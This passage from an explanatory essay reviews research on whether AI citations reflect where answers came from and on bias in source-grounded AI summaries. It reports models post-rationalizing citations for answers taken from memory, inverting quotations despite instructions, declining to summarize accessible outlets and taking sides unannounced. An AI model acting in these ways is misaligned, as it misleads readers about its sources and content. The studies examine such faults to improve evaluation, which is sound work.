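A passage can support a sentence without having played any part in producing it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the passage supports the statement and helped cause the model to make it. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany and supplies a document that names Berlin. The model might take the answer from the document, or it might recall the answer from training and then find a document to cite, which Wallat and colleagues call "post-rationalization". The sentence and the link would be identical in both cases.

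To detect it, they tested Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from documents, on real Google queries with five retrieved passages each. They took a short phrase for which the model had cited a document, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. The bare phrase states no fact, so a model that cites the altered document for it is probably just matching words.

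In 63 to 70 percent of cases, the new answer contained the same phrase. How often the model then cited the altered document depended on what kind of document it was:

| Document with the phrase pasted in | Cited for the phrase |
|---|---|
| Random document | 12% |
| Relevant to the question, but not cited before | 57% |
| Cited before for something else | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues write in their abstract that up to 57 percent of citations lack faithfulness, which goes beyond what they measured. They measured how often the model cited a document because of a planted phrase, and ordinary documents contain no planted phrases. Citing a document about penguins might also be reasonable once it includes the words "Emperor penguin". The much lower rate for random documents suggests that the model did more than match words. Command R+ is also unusually likely to post-rationalize, because it normally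 writes an answer without citations and then writes it again with them.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used a more direct test. They picked a date or other number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked again. A model that still gave the original number must have taken it from memory. Across six small open models, this happened for 1 to 16 percent of the claims tested. In the four larger models, 89 to 100 percent of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages.

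These rates depend on how far the replacement is from the truth. For one model, the rate was 5 percent when Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years and 16 percent when they moved them by more than a century. The rates for current commercial models are also unclear. Within one family of models, the rate generally rose with size, which suggests that larger models might do worse. But the commercial models that Jeripity Venkata tested usually followed the document even when it was false.

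Abbas and colleagues argue that checking for support can't catch this problem, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. This is true when the document and the model's memory agree. But their argument doesn't explain the result of their own experiment, in which an automatic checker did no better than chance even though the cited passages no longer contained the model's number. A person who clicked the link would have seen one date in the answer and another in the source, but the checker missed the contradiction.

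van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied parts of the model's internal calculations from one run into the other to see which parts changed whether it added a citation. The outcome depended heavily on whether the name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer mattered less than they had expected. When they amplified the components involved in citing, the model supplied over 90 percent of the citations it had previously missed, and its answers hardly changed. In this model, at least, answering and citing seem to be partly separate processes.

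If the cited passage supports a sentence, how the model arrived at that sentence mostly doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to know whether it is true. A city's official fare table is equally good evidence of the fare whether the model read the table or remembered the number.

Whether an answer comes from the documents or from the model's training matters more when the documents change. Suppose a model learned in training that a city's bus fare is $2.50, and a user's documents give the same figure. The model answers correctly with a correct citation, and the user comes to trust it. Then the fare rises to $2.75 and the user uploads the new table. A model that had been using the documents will give the new fare, but one that had been relying on its training may still answer $2.50 and cite the new table, which contradicts it. The earlier correct citations were no evidence that the tool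 would reflect the change. A model that starts with an answer and then searches for a source to support it may also miss documents that disagree.

### Whether readers trust and open citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each participant saw answers with zero, one or five citations. For some participants the links were search results for the answer, and for others they were random links from other people's questions. People trusted answers with citations more, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

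People trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones. Ding and colleagues write that even random citations raised trust, but the one direct comparison they describe between random links and no links covers only answers whose links participants had checked. In that comparison, the average ratings were 7.55 with random links and 7.73 with none, a difference small enough to be chance. Random citations thus seem to no longer raise trust once someone checks them.

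Participants checked the links on only 9.8 percent of the answers that had them, and "checking" meant hovering over a link to see the web address. Answers with checked links got lower trust ratings, but this doesn't show that checking reduces trust, since people may check the answers they already doubt.

Looking at citations may not be enough to catch invalid ones. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a large experiment, participants who saw references spent more time on their first task, but the researchers found no evidence that people noticed when some references were invalid.

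Other studies also find little checking:

- In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), a user study of several chatbots, ChatGPT's users checked references the most. They hovered over about 22 percent and clicked about 12 percent. Satisfaction was high for most of the chatbots, including some with less accurate references.
- Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analyzed a month of browsing by 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked a cited source in about 1 percent of their visits to pages with an AI Overview.
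- In a small survey of researchers in *GhostCite* (2026), 13 of 75 AI users admitted citing papers that an AI had suggested without reading them.

The 1 percent figure is probably too low for people using a notebook. Many searches are for trivial facts, and someone writing a thesis has more reason to check. Chapekis and colleagues also counted clicks on only the first three sources, and they collected the overviews some days after the searches, so the links may have changed. But these differences can't easily explain the gap between these rates and the 69 percent of Sood's readers who said they always double-check.

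### What a click reveals

The best argument for citations is that they make checking quick, even if most people don't bother. Without links, a user who doubted one sentence about the 50 bus reports might have to search a million words. With a link to the passage, checking takes perhaps 15 seconds, so a user could check an answer with 30 citations in under eight minutes.

Checking a few citations can show that a tool is unreliable, but it will usually miss the rare mistakes of a reliable one. If a quarter of a tool's citations are bad, opening five at random will expose at least one bad citation 76 percent of the time. If 2 percent are bad, opening five will expose one only about 10 percent of the time. When a particular number matters, the reader therefore has to open the link cited for it.

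Opening the cited link works well when the answer and the source plainly disagree. The Times article describes an AI Overview that said the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987, when it actually opened in 1986. Of the three linked pages, one gave no date, one was vague, and the third, from Wikipedia, gave both years. Another overview said there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but linked to the organization's website, which lists him. Anyone who opened these links could have seen that something was wrong.

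Other problems are harder or impossible to find this way:

| Problem | Does opening the link reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Wrong number, date or quotation | Yes |
| Dropped "may", or a claim credited to the wrong person | Usually, if the reader also reads the surrounding text |
| Unsupported sentence with no citation | No, there is no link to open |
| False statement in the source itself | Only if the reader has reason to doubt the source |
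| Important finding left out | No, unless it happens to be near the cited passage |
| Slanted choice of passages | No, each passage supports its sentence |
| Contrary evidence in another document | No |

The BBC journalist Thomas Germain demonstrated the problem of false sources with a blog post claiming that he had won a hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota, an event he had invented. Within a day, Google was naming him as the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and citing his victory. A reader who followed the source to Germain's own website might have become suspicious, but the post fully supported the answer.

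Missing evidence is even harder to detect, because links lead only to what the tool cited. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked research tools 168 questions on debated topics, such as why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels. GPT-5's deep research mode had the most accurate citations of the tools compared, at 79 percent, but 55 percent of its answers to these questions gave only one side. This is partly because the wording of such a question invites a one-sided answer. Still, a reader could open every link in such an answer, find that each passage supports its sentence, and never learn what the other side's evidence was.

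The reader has to look beyond an answer's links to find what it left out. For the Harwick report, reading the summary or the table of all 12 routes would be enough. With 50 reports, the reader could search them for terms missing from the answer, or ask the tool for evidence against its conclusion. The reader will have to check the citations for that evidence in the same way.

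## Bias in summaries that are faithful to their sources

A summary can be biased even if its sources support every sentence in it. Here are three invented sources about Harwick's buses:

> According to the finance report, fare revenue rose from $20 million in 2018 to $22 million in 2019, after the fare went up in January. The extra money paid for four new buses. According to the operations report, the share of buses running on time rose from 78 percent in 2018 to 88 percent in 2019, and ridership fell from 10 million trips to 9 million. In a survey of 400 passengers on route 9, 240 said they ride less often since the fare went up, and 300 said they find the service more reliable.

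A tool could write this summary:

> After Harwick raised its bus fare in 2019, revenue grew by $2 million, which paid for four new buses. The share of buses running on time rose from 78 to 88 percent. Three-quarters of the route 9 passengers surveyed find the service more reliable.

Or it could write this one:

> After Harwick raised its bus fare in 2019, ridership fell by a million trips. Three in five of the route 9 passengers surveyed ride less often. The city has four new buses, but about one bus in eight still ran late.

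Someone who reads only the first summary will probably think the fare increase worked, and someone who reads only the second will probably think it failed. A checker that tests each sentence against the sources would pass both. The sources contain six main facts and each summary uses four. There are 15 ways to choose four facts from six and 24 ways to order them, so a tool could produce 360 faithful summaries by varying only the selection and order of facts. The wording matters too. Both summaries use the punctuality figure, but one gives the rise to 88 percent on time and the other gives the 12 percent that were not on time.

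Both summaries might violate Rashkin and colleagues' rule against leaving out important context, but an annotator would first have to decide which of the six facts are important.

### Biased compared with what?

Bias here means a departure from a stated standard. Studies of summaries use several standards, and a summary that meets one may be biased by another. Suppose a notebook holds four documents that favor the fare increase and one that opposes it. The objections should get half the summary if the standard is equal space for each side, but only a fifth if the standard is the proportions of the sources.

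Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, show how much this choice can matter. They counted words such as "he" and "mother" in two large collections of news articles and found that 62 percent of the gendered words in one collection, and 74 percent in the other, were male. They then wrote some very simple summarizers. One picked three sentences at random. Another, which they named "Sexist", picked the sentences with the most male words from articles about sport and the most female words from articles about family. The bias score was in effect

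|male share in the summaries − male share under the standard|

Measured against equal shares of men and women, the random summarizer scored 0.15 on the first collection and the sexist one scored 0.02, so the sexist one looked almost perfectly fair. It had added women to the family stories, which offset the men in the sports stories. Measured against the articles' own proportions, the random summarizer scored 0.02 and the sexist one scored 0.10, so the sexist one correctly came out as more biased.

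Steen and Markert prefer the second standard, under which a summarizer should reflect its input without amplifying any bias in it. This standard suits a source-grounded tool, but it means that a summary of slanted documents should also be slanted.

### Slant from the set of sources

Source-set bias is a slant that comes from which documents the user or the tool supplied. If a notebook holds only the city council's press releases, a faithful answer about the fare increase will give the council's view of it. Making the model more faithful cannot fix this. Johnson's Gold Rush notebook had this problem until he added accounts of the people the militia drove out.

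The slant can also be hard to detect by counting how often men and women appear. In the news collections that Steen and Markert examined, articles with mostly male words contained more sports vocabulary, while those with mostly female words contained more words such as "husband" and "children". Adding articles about women from the same collection would have balanced the numbers but might have brought in mostly family stories.

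Collecting all the coverage of an event doesn't guarantee balance either. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) groups 742 news articles into 181 events, each covered by at least one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning outlet. Events with three articles had one of each. For events with six to nine, most of the additional articles came from left-leaning outlets. Uploading all of this collection's articles on one of those larger events would therefore produce a more lopsided notebook than uploading one article of each kind.

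### Slant from the search

When a notebook is too big for the context window, the search that selects passages for the model can introduce its own bias, called retrieval bias. The selected passages are then slanted compared with the whole collection.

Suppose a notebook has one document from each side of the fare debate, but the council's submission fills 80 passages and the passenger group's letter fills 4. The search returns 20 passages. If it rated all 84 equally relevant and in effect picked at random, the model would receive about one passage from the letter on average, and about a third of the time it would receive none. The model's input would come mostly from the council's submission, even though the list of sources looks balanced.

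The wording of a question can also affect which passages the tool retrieves. "Why was the fare increase a mistake?" is closer in meaning to passages that criticize the increase, so an embedding search will tend to rank those passages higher. This may partly explain why Narayanan Venkit and colleagues got one-sided answers to questions about debated topics.

When a tool searches the web, the user may not know which sources it could have chosen. Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* that researchers have studied how search engines rank pages, but that how web-connected models select outlets is more opaque. Some tools may leave out an outlet altogether. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, a study of browsers with built-in AI, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) planned to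 include the right-wing sites Breitbart and ZeroHedge. They dropped both because the browsers consistently declined to summarize the sites' pages, even though the pages were accessible. One browser, Comet, attributed its refusals to the user's or organization's settings. The refusals may have had a technical or legal cause, but a reader who relied on those summaries would still have missed both outlets.

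### Political slant in news summaries

The remaining slant comes from the model itself, through which facts it includes (selection bias) and how it orders and words them (framing bias). Most of the evidence is about American politics, and the studies disagree even about which way the models lean.

In the best-known early study, *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024) collected 20,344 news articles on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Four models each wrote three summaries of every article: an ordinary one, a pro-Democratic one and a pro-Republican one. The standard was that the ordinary summary should be equally close to both partisan versions. To measure closeness, they trained classifiers to tell the ordinary summaries from each partisan kind, and computed

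P = accuracy (Democratic vs ordinary) − accuracy (Republican vs ordinary)

A negative P means the ordinary summaries were harder to tell from the pro-Democratic ones. P averaged −2.83 percentage points. The lowest and highest scores both came from articles about guns, where Google's PaLM 2 scored −9.49 and Vicuna, a small open model, scored +1.33.

These differences are small. The classifiers were right about 55 percent of the time for the Democratic versions and 58 percent for the Republican ones, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The measure also can't separate the models' slant from that of the articles. If the articles tended to favor stricter gun laws, a faithful summary would resemble the pro-Democratic version. All four models are also now obsolete.

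In early 2026, Xia and colleagues had the AI features in Chrome, Edge and Comet summarize 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets, then compared each of the 41,331 summaries with its original article. GPT-5.2 rated the slant of every article and summary. On average, 28 percent of left-leaning articles and 33 percent of right-leaning ones had summaries that were less slanted than the original, while 95 percent of neutral articles had neutral summaries. The summaries also removed or reduced anger in 56 percent of the articles that expressed it.

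Some of this softening is probably measurement error. GPT-5.2 matched a human annotator's rating of slant on 80 of 100 sampled texts. If it wrongly rated an article as slanted, it would tend to rate the summary as neutral, which would count as softening. But such errors can't easily explain the differences between browsers. Edge softened 53 percent of right-leaning articles and 34 percent of left-leaning ones, while Chrome and Comet treated the two sides about equally.

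All three browsers treated attitudes toward the Republican Party unevenly. Their summaries neutralized 41 percent of the 835 favorable articles but only 23 percent of the 4,203 hostile ones. This raised the ratio of hostile to favorable pieces from about 5 to 1 in the articles to 6.6 to 1 in the summaries, leaving aside neutral articles whose summaries took on a stance. Whether the summaries were more biased than the articles depends on the standard. Those that took a side were more lopsided, but fewer took a side, and the surplus of hostile pieces shrank from about 3,400 to 2,800. For attitudes toward Democrats, the ratio barely changed.

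Xia and colleagues looked at examples and concluded that the uneven treatment may reflect how the articles express their views, so it doesn't necessarily come from a preference in the models. For instance, a summary can easily drop an admiring adjective, but if an article's hostility lies in the events it reports, a summary has to include them.

When models combine several articles, their own slant may matter more because they have more material to select from. Huang and colleagues gave 13 open models equal numbers of left, centrist and right articles about the same events, then used a classifier to estimate how much of the summaries' content was left, centrist and right. Their standard here was a third for each. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

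| Model | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 54 | 7 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 27 | 22 | 51 |
| Llama 3 70B | 38 | 5 | 56 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 41 | 21 | 38 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 | 9 | 66 |

Ten of the 13 models produced more right-leaning than left-leaning content, and all of them produced too little from the center. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite, with summaries converging toward the center. The study tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, and scored the summaries with a single automatic evaluator. Grok 4's summaries were by far the most ideologically expressive.

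The two studies used different models and different automatic raters, and I doubt the models alone explain the contradiction. Huang and colleagues trained their classifier on news articles, so it may identify "center" by features of centrist outlets' writing that a model's summary lacks. If so, even a balanced summary would score below a third for the center. The result for browsers fits better with a move toward the center, but it also depends on an AI rater. There is therefore fairly good evidence that models change the slant of what they summarize, but only weak evidence about which party benefits.

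Framing is harder to measure than a party lean. *NeuS* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2022) divides it into informational bias, which comes from extra or speculative details, and lexical bias, which comes from word choice. The paper compares headlines about a fatal shooting in Portland, where a left-leaning outlet called the shooter a "suspect" and the dead man a "right-wing protester", while a right-leaning outlet called the shooter an "Antifa-supporting gunman" and the dead man a "victim".

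Lee and colleagues measured bias against neutral summaries written by experts at AllSides, a website that shows coverage from left, right and center side by side. Their score ignores every word that also appears in the expert's summary, then adds up the emotional intensity of the strongly positive or negative words that remain. A summary of a riot can use the word "riot" without penalty if the expert did. When people compared pairs of summaries and picked the more biased one, the score agreed with them 80 percent of the time. But the score measures emotional language, and the two Harwick summaries contain almost none, so it would barely distinguish them.

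Removing emotional language can also count as a fault. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025) proposes a method for keeping a journalist's morally charged words in a summary, because those words express the journalist's judgment of events. By that standard, many of the browser summaries that were calmer than their source articles were also less faithful to the articles' framing.

### The same care record for a man and a woman

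Gender allows a cleaner test than politics, because a researcher can change a person's gender in a document and leave everything else alone. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, did this with social workers' descriptions of 617 older people in London. Each description had a male and a female version. The standard, known as counterfactual fairness, was

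P(summary | record, woman) = P(summary | record, man)

In other words, changing only the gender should not change how likely the model is to write any given summary, apart from words such as "she". Four models summarized both versions at six maximum lengths, which produced 29,616 summaries. Two of the models dated from 2019. The other two were small open models from 2024, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3. Rickman then counted words related to several themes:

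| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any theme or word. Gemma used 5 percent more physical health words and 8 percent more mental health words for men. Those averages are modest, but the differences in individual cases could be large. Gemma described one 84-year-old man as living alone with a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility. Given the same record with the gender changed, it described the woman as independent "despite her limitations" and able to maintain her personal care. In another pair of summaries, it named the man's delirium, chest infection and Covid-19 but referred to the woman's as "health complications".

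These differences came mostly from omissions. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms that were missing from the original records and found only 18 cases across the four models. A check for unsupported diagnoses would therefore have found almost nothing wrong with Gemma.

A bias score also needs interpreting, because negative language does not necessarily harm the person it describes. In the study, Gemma's summaries were more negative about men, but councils allocate care according to need, so a blunt description of someone's problems may help that person get care that a polite one might delay. Rickman did not test whether care workers would make different decisions after reading the summaries.

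Llama 3's result shows that this bias isn't inevitable, but it doesn't show that the model is unbiased in other work. Rickman cites a study that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarized material from Wikipedia.

Swapping names works less well as a test of bias when the two people are not interchangeable. In *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, Zhou and Tan swapped Donald Trump and Joe Biden in news articles and found consistent differences in the summaries, including less emphasis on Trump's presence. But an article about something Trump did may become false or implausible with Biden's name in it. A model could summarize the two versions differently because of facts about the men in its training data, without favoring either.

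### Whatever comes first

Position bias is a tendency to draw too much on one part of a text, usually the beginning. It can slant a summary even if the model has no political or social bias. If a review of a proposed fare increase describes the benefits in its first chapter and the objections in its last, a model that relies on the opening will produce a summary that favors the increase.

Chhabra, Askari and Mohapatra (2024), in *Revisiting Zero-Shot Abstractive Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models*, measured whether models favor certain parts of an article when summarizing it. They divided each article into ten parts, matched every summary sentence to the article sentence it most resembled, and compared the results for models and human summarizers. Because human summaries were the standard, a model that draws heavily on the opening does not count as biased if people do the same.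 News writers usually put the main facts first, and people summarizing news often draw on the opening too.

GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 had little position bias on three of the four collections. On the fourth, they had to reduce articles of up to 286 sentences to one or two sentences, and they drew much more heavily on the opening than people did. The models are old, but a user who asks for a one-sentence summary of a long report should still check whether it reflects the report's conclusion.

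The order of whole documents seems to matter less. Huang and colleagues put the left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning articles first and found no significant effect on the quality or fairness of the summaries. But each set of articles contained fewer than 5,000 words, so this result may not hold for a notebook of 50 long reports.

### Where grounding reduces bias

Grounding can reduce bias when a document states a fact that the model would otherwise fill in with a stereotype. Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, offers a definition that helps explain this. It treats bias as acting on a prior inclination and ignoring the case at hand:

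B = 1 / D(P(output | input) ‖ P(output))

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. If the input makes no difference to the output, D is zero and B is infinite.

Suppose a model with no information about a nurse writes "she" 90 percent of the time. A user uploads a staff list that includes a nurse called Mr. Okafor. If the model then writes "he" 99 percent of the time, B is about 0.45. If it writes "he" only 15 percent of the time, B is about 82. One case isn't enough to judge a model, because a model that correctly writes "she" about a female nurse will also stay close to its default. Over many documents, though, a model that follows its sources will have a lower B than one that follows its defaults.

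Steen and Markert's experiments support this, at least for older models. They made 20 versions of each of 683 news documents, changing names, pronouns and titles to make people male or female. Gender had almost no effect on which people the models mentioned in their summaries. The bias appeared mainly in hallucinations, where the models added details that weren't in the source. For example, one model called a woman the "first female executive" of her company when the article contained no such claim.

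More faithful summaries should therefore directly reduce this kind of bias. Better faithfulness would do little about the illnesses Gemma left out of its care-record summaries, because the records already included them. Resnik argues that training gives a model no basis for distinguishing an acceptable generalization (nurses work in healthcare) from an unacceptable one (a woman at a party is more likely to be a nurse). Grounding doesn't remove those associations from the model's parameters, so they can still influence which facts it prioritizes.

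### What users and developers can do

A balanced set of sources helps with source-set bias, but the models Huang and colleagues tested still produced uneven summaries from equal numbers of articles. Balancing the number of documents also fails if the search picks 19 passages from one document and 1 from another. A developer could limit how many passages each document contributes, and a user can get a similar effect by questioning each document separately.

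Prompts that ask for fairness have mixed effects. Huang and colleagues tried four on medium-sized models. The most consistent one gave step-by-step instructions to identify the different viewpoints, represent them in proportion and avoid adding opinions. Telling the models each publisher's political leaning made their summaries worse. None of the prompts did much to preserve how positively or negatively the sources described particular people and organizations, and all four made the summaries mention fewer of the people and organizations in the sources.

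Instructions can also fail outright. *Fair or Framed?* examined 10,850 news articles that seven models wrote from supplied opinions on 31 topics. The articles leaned left, and neutral ones were rare even when the opinions were balanced. The models amplified their preferred view when it was in the minority and otherwise went along with the majority. In 33 to 38 percent of quotations, they changed a supporter's statement to express the opposite view, despite explicit instructions not to distort. Comparing these unfaithful quotations with the originals would expose the changes, but it would not reveal the extra space given to a preferred view.

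Another approach is to summarize each side separately. *AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2026) describes a system that takes a Reddit discussion, lists reasons to agree and disagree with a claim, summarizes each list, and then merges the two summaries. Readers can compare the merged version with the separate ones, which makes omissions much easier to notice. But the evaluation provides little evidence about whether the summaries are fair. Ghosh and colleagues used Grammarly to score them for fluency, which they acknowledge doesn't measure whether the viewpoints were preserved. The system also reduces a debate to two sides, so it has no list for a Harwick passenger who supports the higher fare but wants a discount for pensioners.

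A simpler version that works in any tool is to ask for disagreement. A user who has read the favorable summary of the Harwick sources could ask which facts in them count against the fare increase. The answer should then include the fall in ridership and the survey result. This question is also slanted, so it works best when paired with one about the facts in favor.

Counterfactual tests are the best way to find out whether a particular detail affects the output. A council that wants to use AI for care records could repeat Rickman's method on its own documents before choosing a model. It would need many records, because a model's output varies between runs and a single pair won't reliably show a 5 percent difference in word counts. A user can still learn something from a smaller test. If a notebook contains a council's proposal and a passenger group's criticism, the user can swap the two names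 in a copy, request several summaries of each version, and see whether the proposal gets more space when it is attributed to the council.

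## Whether a summary can be a view from nowhere

Every measure of bias in the previous section needed a standard, such as equal space for each side or the proportions of the sources. A summary written from no standpoint would not need such a standard. The usual name for that idea is the "view from nowhere", the title of a 1986 book by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Other writers who have since attacked the idea or borrowed the phrase don't all mean the same thing by it.

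### Nagel, Haraway, Harding and Rosen

For Nagel, objectivity is a matter of degree. People become more objective by stepping back from a view they hold and forming a wider account that includes that view and explains why someone in their position would have it. For example, when a child watches the sun go down, an astronomer can explain why it seems to sink for anyone standing on a turning planet. The astronomer's account depends less on where the observer is. Nagel thought stepping back was worthwhile but limited. No one can do it completely, since even the astronomer has a human mind, and a detached account tends to leave out what an experience is like for the person having it.

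A summary can take the same kind of step. Instead of stating that the fare increase was a mistake, it can report that passengers who now ride less called it a mistake and that the finance department, which had buses to pay for, defended it. The reader then gets two views, each connected to the situation of the people who hold it.

The historian of science Donna Haraway was much more hostile to the idea. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) quotes her 1988 essay, in which she calls it the "god trick of seeing everything from nowhere". Haraway argued that all seeing happens from some body or instrument, and that people who hide their location avoid answering for their claims. She also rejected the relativist view that every view is as good as every other, and held that people reach a larger view by starting from a particular place and connecting it with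 others.

The philosopher Sandra Harding argued in 1991 that science needed more objectivity, because its usual checks catch errors that one researcher makes and another doesn't, but miss assumptions that a whole field shares. She proposed "strong objectivity", which extends the checks to researchers' own background beliefs and starts from the lives of people the field has neglected. In the Harwick example, the survey reached 400 passengers on route 9, so it could not have reached anyone who had given up the bus altogether. The finance and operations reports don't cover those people either, so even a perfectly balanced summary of all three sources would leave them out.

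Jay Rosen, a press critic at New York University, borrowed the phrase from Nagel to criticize newsrooms. He objects to reporters who quote two opposing sides, place themselves halfway between, and offer their lack of a stated view as a reason for trust. He would rather reporters say where they are coming from and show their evidence. He doesn't object to checking facts or to stepping back in Nagel's sense.

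### The argument that every summary has a standpoint

None of these four was writing about AI summaries, but their work suggests an argument against neutral ones:

1. A summary requires choices of content, order and wording.
2. The sources do not settle those choices.
3. The model settles them through dispositions that come from its training data, its tuning, its system instructions and the user's question.
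4. So the summary has a standpoint, even if no person holds it.

The first premise holds even for mechanical summaries. A program that prints the first sentence of every document, or three sentences picked at random, chooses nothing as it runs, but somebody chose the rule. First sentences work well for news stories and badly for reports that open with acknowledgments. Random selection doesn't favor any part of a document, but each summary still either includes the revenue figure or omits it. The premise fails only where nothing has to be left out. If the source is a fare table and the user asks for the adult fare, "$2.50" leaves hardly any room for a standpoint.

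The second premise is easier to attack, because documents often indicate what matters in them. A medical trial specifies its main outcome in advance, many reports have a chapter of conclusions, and clinicians agree reasonably well on what a patient summary should contain. The user's question narrows the choice further. Together, these can determine most of what belongs in a summary of one report. But a tool that follows an author's emphasis adopts that author's standpoint, which matters when another author disagrees. Harwick's finance report presumably treats revenue as the main result, while the operations report is about punctuality and ridership. Neither document can establish that its subject matters more. The premise is therefore much stronger for a notebook about a dispute than for a single report with a clear conclusion.

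For the third premise, it helps to write the probability of a summary s as

p(s | D, I, q; θ)

where D is the documents, I the system instructions, q the question and θ the model's parameters. If the documents settled everything that matters, changing I, q or θ would alter only the phrasing. In practice these do change the content. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite an audit in which the framing of the context explained about 90 percent of the variation in models' answers to a political questionnaire. They also describe a well-known collection of training text, C4, whose makers tried to filter out harmful content and in doing so removed text in African-American English and text about LGBTQ people.

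A model can still lean toward one framing even though software picks each token partly at random. If 70 of 100 summaries of the Harwick sources open with revenue and 30 with ridership, the model leans toward revenue, however random any single run is. A model that split 50–50, which is possible in principle, would have no lean on average, but each user would still read only one of the summaries. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about models that are neutral only in expectation.

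The step to the conclusion is the most doubtful. A standpoint normally belongs to somebody who has interests and can defend what they say. A sieve separates large stones from small ones without having a view about them, and a model may likewise select facts without having a standpoint.

In this argument, a summary's "standpoint" need only be a consistent pattern of emphasis that serves some readers' purposes better than others'. A summary has a standpoint in the sense of a person's outlook only by metaphor. Suppose Harwick's council briefs its members from AI summaries for a year, and nine in ten of the summaries open with revenue. The members will end up knowing more about money than about passengers, just as they would if an official who cared mainly about money had written the briefings. They could ask the official to justify the emphasis, but with the tool they would have to test it or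 ask the company that runs it.

In this weaker sense, the argument works for most summaries that compress disputed material, but it doesn't show that they are all equally slanted. Similarly, some flat maps are much less misleading than others, even though none can preserve both the shapes and the areas of the globe.

### Approximating neutrality

Fisher and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about politics. They argue that the center is itself a political position, that staying silent tends to favor the stronger side, and that nobody can fully verify an answer's effects or the intentions behind it. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and propose eight ways to approximate it. The table applies each one to a user's question about whether Harwick's fare increase was a good idea.

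| Technique | What the tool would do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Decline to answer | The user learns nothing |
| Avoidance | State the old and new fares | The question goes unanswered |
| Reasonable pluralism | Present every reasonable view | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | Answer, and label the answer's slant | A labeled slant can still persuade |
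| Uniform neutrality | Give officials and passengers the same answer | It ignores what each of them needs |
| Reflective neutrality | Answer from the user's own viewpoint | It reinforces what the user already thinks |
| System transparency | Publish the tool's measured leanings | Users who know of a slant can still be swayed by it |
| Neutrality through diversity | Leave users to choose among tools with different slants | Contradictory answers may confuse people |

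Two of these, uniform and reflective neutrality, are opposites. Fisher and colleagues define uniform neutrality as M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L), meaning that model M gives nearly the same output for input x whatever it knows about the user (K or L). Reflective neutrality requires the output to change with the user. A company's promise of neutrality therefore means very little unless the company specifies which kind.

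Fisher and colleagues also tested several models that are now old. On questions of political opinion, GPT-4o presented several viewpoints 99.3 percent of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in about 21 percent of its answers. These figures are rough because GPT-4o labeled the answers, including its own, and agreement in a human check was only 75 percent.

Fisher and colleagues turned articles of the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions and decided that a model should answer them directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead presented several viewpoints 69 percent of the time. Whether that is too much balance depends on whether the reader thinks those rights are open to debate, and a technique for balancing views can't determine which questions need balance.

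### Tests of even-handedness

In late 2025 two companies published their own tests. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposite sides, such as a persuasive essay for Democratic healthcare policy and another for Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. A model scored well on even-handedness if it gave both sides similar depth, engagement and evidence. A separate measure recorded how often answers acknowledged opposing views.

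| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledged opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 31% or less |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 31% or less |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

The two columns rank the models quite differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first for even-handedness, although it acknowledged opposing views no more often than Llama 4, which came last. A model can get a high even-handedness score by writing two equally good one-sided essays. This kind of fairness is reasonable for someone who wants help with an essay, but a user who asks for a summary of a dispute gets only one answer and needs both sides in it.

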